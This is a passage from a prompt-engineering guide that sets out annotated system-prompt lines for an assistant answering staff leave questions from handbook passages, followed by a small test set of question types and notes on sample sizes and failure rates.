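| Answer staff questions about leave from the handbook passages above. People plan holidays around your answers, so a wrong number is worse than a missing one. | States the task and the purpose of the rules, as Anthropic recommends. It gives the model no expert role to live up to. |
| Take every number, date and condition from the passages or the question. You may do arithmetic with them if you show the sum. | Combines the source restriction and the outside-knowledge ban in one firm rule. The model can still use what it knows to understand the text, and a program can check the numbers. |
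| Keep any words that limit a rule, such as "with a manager's approval" or "full-time staff". | Guards against strengthened claims, especially in short answers. |
| After each sentence that reports the handbook, give the passage's label, such as [A]. If you found nothing on a point, say so without a label. | Lets the model admit a gap without citing a passage that doesn't support the admission. |
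| Treat each part of the question separately. Answer the parts that the passages cover. For any other part, write "I found no passage on" and name what is missing. | Covers partial answers, and avoids claiming that the whole handbook is silent. |
| If a passage covers a different year or group of staff, say which. If passages disagree, give both versions. | Makes problems of scope and conflict visible to the employee. |
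| If a passage looks wrong, report it anyway. You may add one sentence beginning "Possible error:", without suggesting another figure. | Allows the model to disagree openly but not to replace the handbook's figure with its own. |

The application would put the passages first, then these lines, then the question. Only the line about numbers is close to an absolute rule, because an invented number is never acceptable here. Deciding whether a passage covers a question, by contrast, takes judgement. The prompt is an illustration, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. The line about possible errors is the least certain to work, since models may use it too rarely or too often.

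### A small test set

Before relying on the prompt, the developer can test it with at least five types of question. In these examples, Passages A and B are unchanged except where the table shows a change.

| Type | Passages and question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer present | A and B. "How much leave do I get?" | "25 days [A]" | Declines, or gives another number |
| Answer absent | A and B. "Can I sell unused leave?" | "I found no passage on selling leave" | "No", or "yes" |
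| Partial answer | A and B. "How many days can I carry over?" | Gives the rule about approval [B] and says it found no limit | "Five days", or declines without giving the rule |
| False passage | A, changed to 28 days. "How much leave do I get?" | "28 days [A]", with or without a possible error | "25 days [A]" |
| Out of scope | A, changed to cover full-time staff only. "I work part-time. How much leave do I get?" | Says that the 25 days apply to full-time staff and that it found no figure for part-timers | "You get 25 days [A]" |

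This assistant passes if it repeats the number in the false passage, because it is supposed to follow the handbook. The developer should also include an absurd figure, such as 250 days, to see whether the model ever flags an error.

Ten questions of each type are enough to reveal gross failures but not to show that a failure is rare. If a model passes all ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For larger numbers, a useful approximation is

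highest plausible failure rate after no failures ≈ 3 / number of questions

so 100 questions without a failure suggest a rate below about 3%. These should be different questions, because asking one question 100 times shows only how consistent the model is on that question.

The developer should keep the five results separate and weight them by how often each type occurs in real use.

The same test set can show which lines the prompt needs. OpenAI recommends starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the tests after each removal. Retesting each time matters because when two lines overlap, as with the restriction and the ban, removing one may change almost nothing, but then removing the other may change a great deal.
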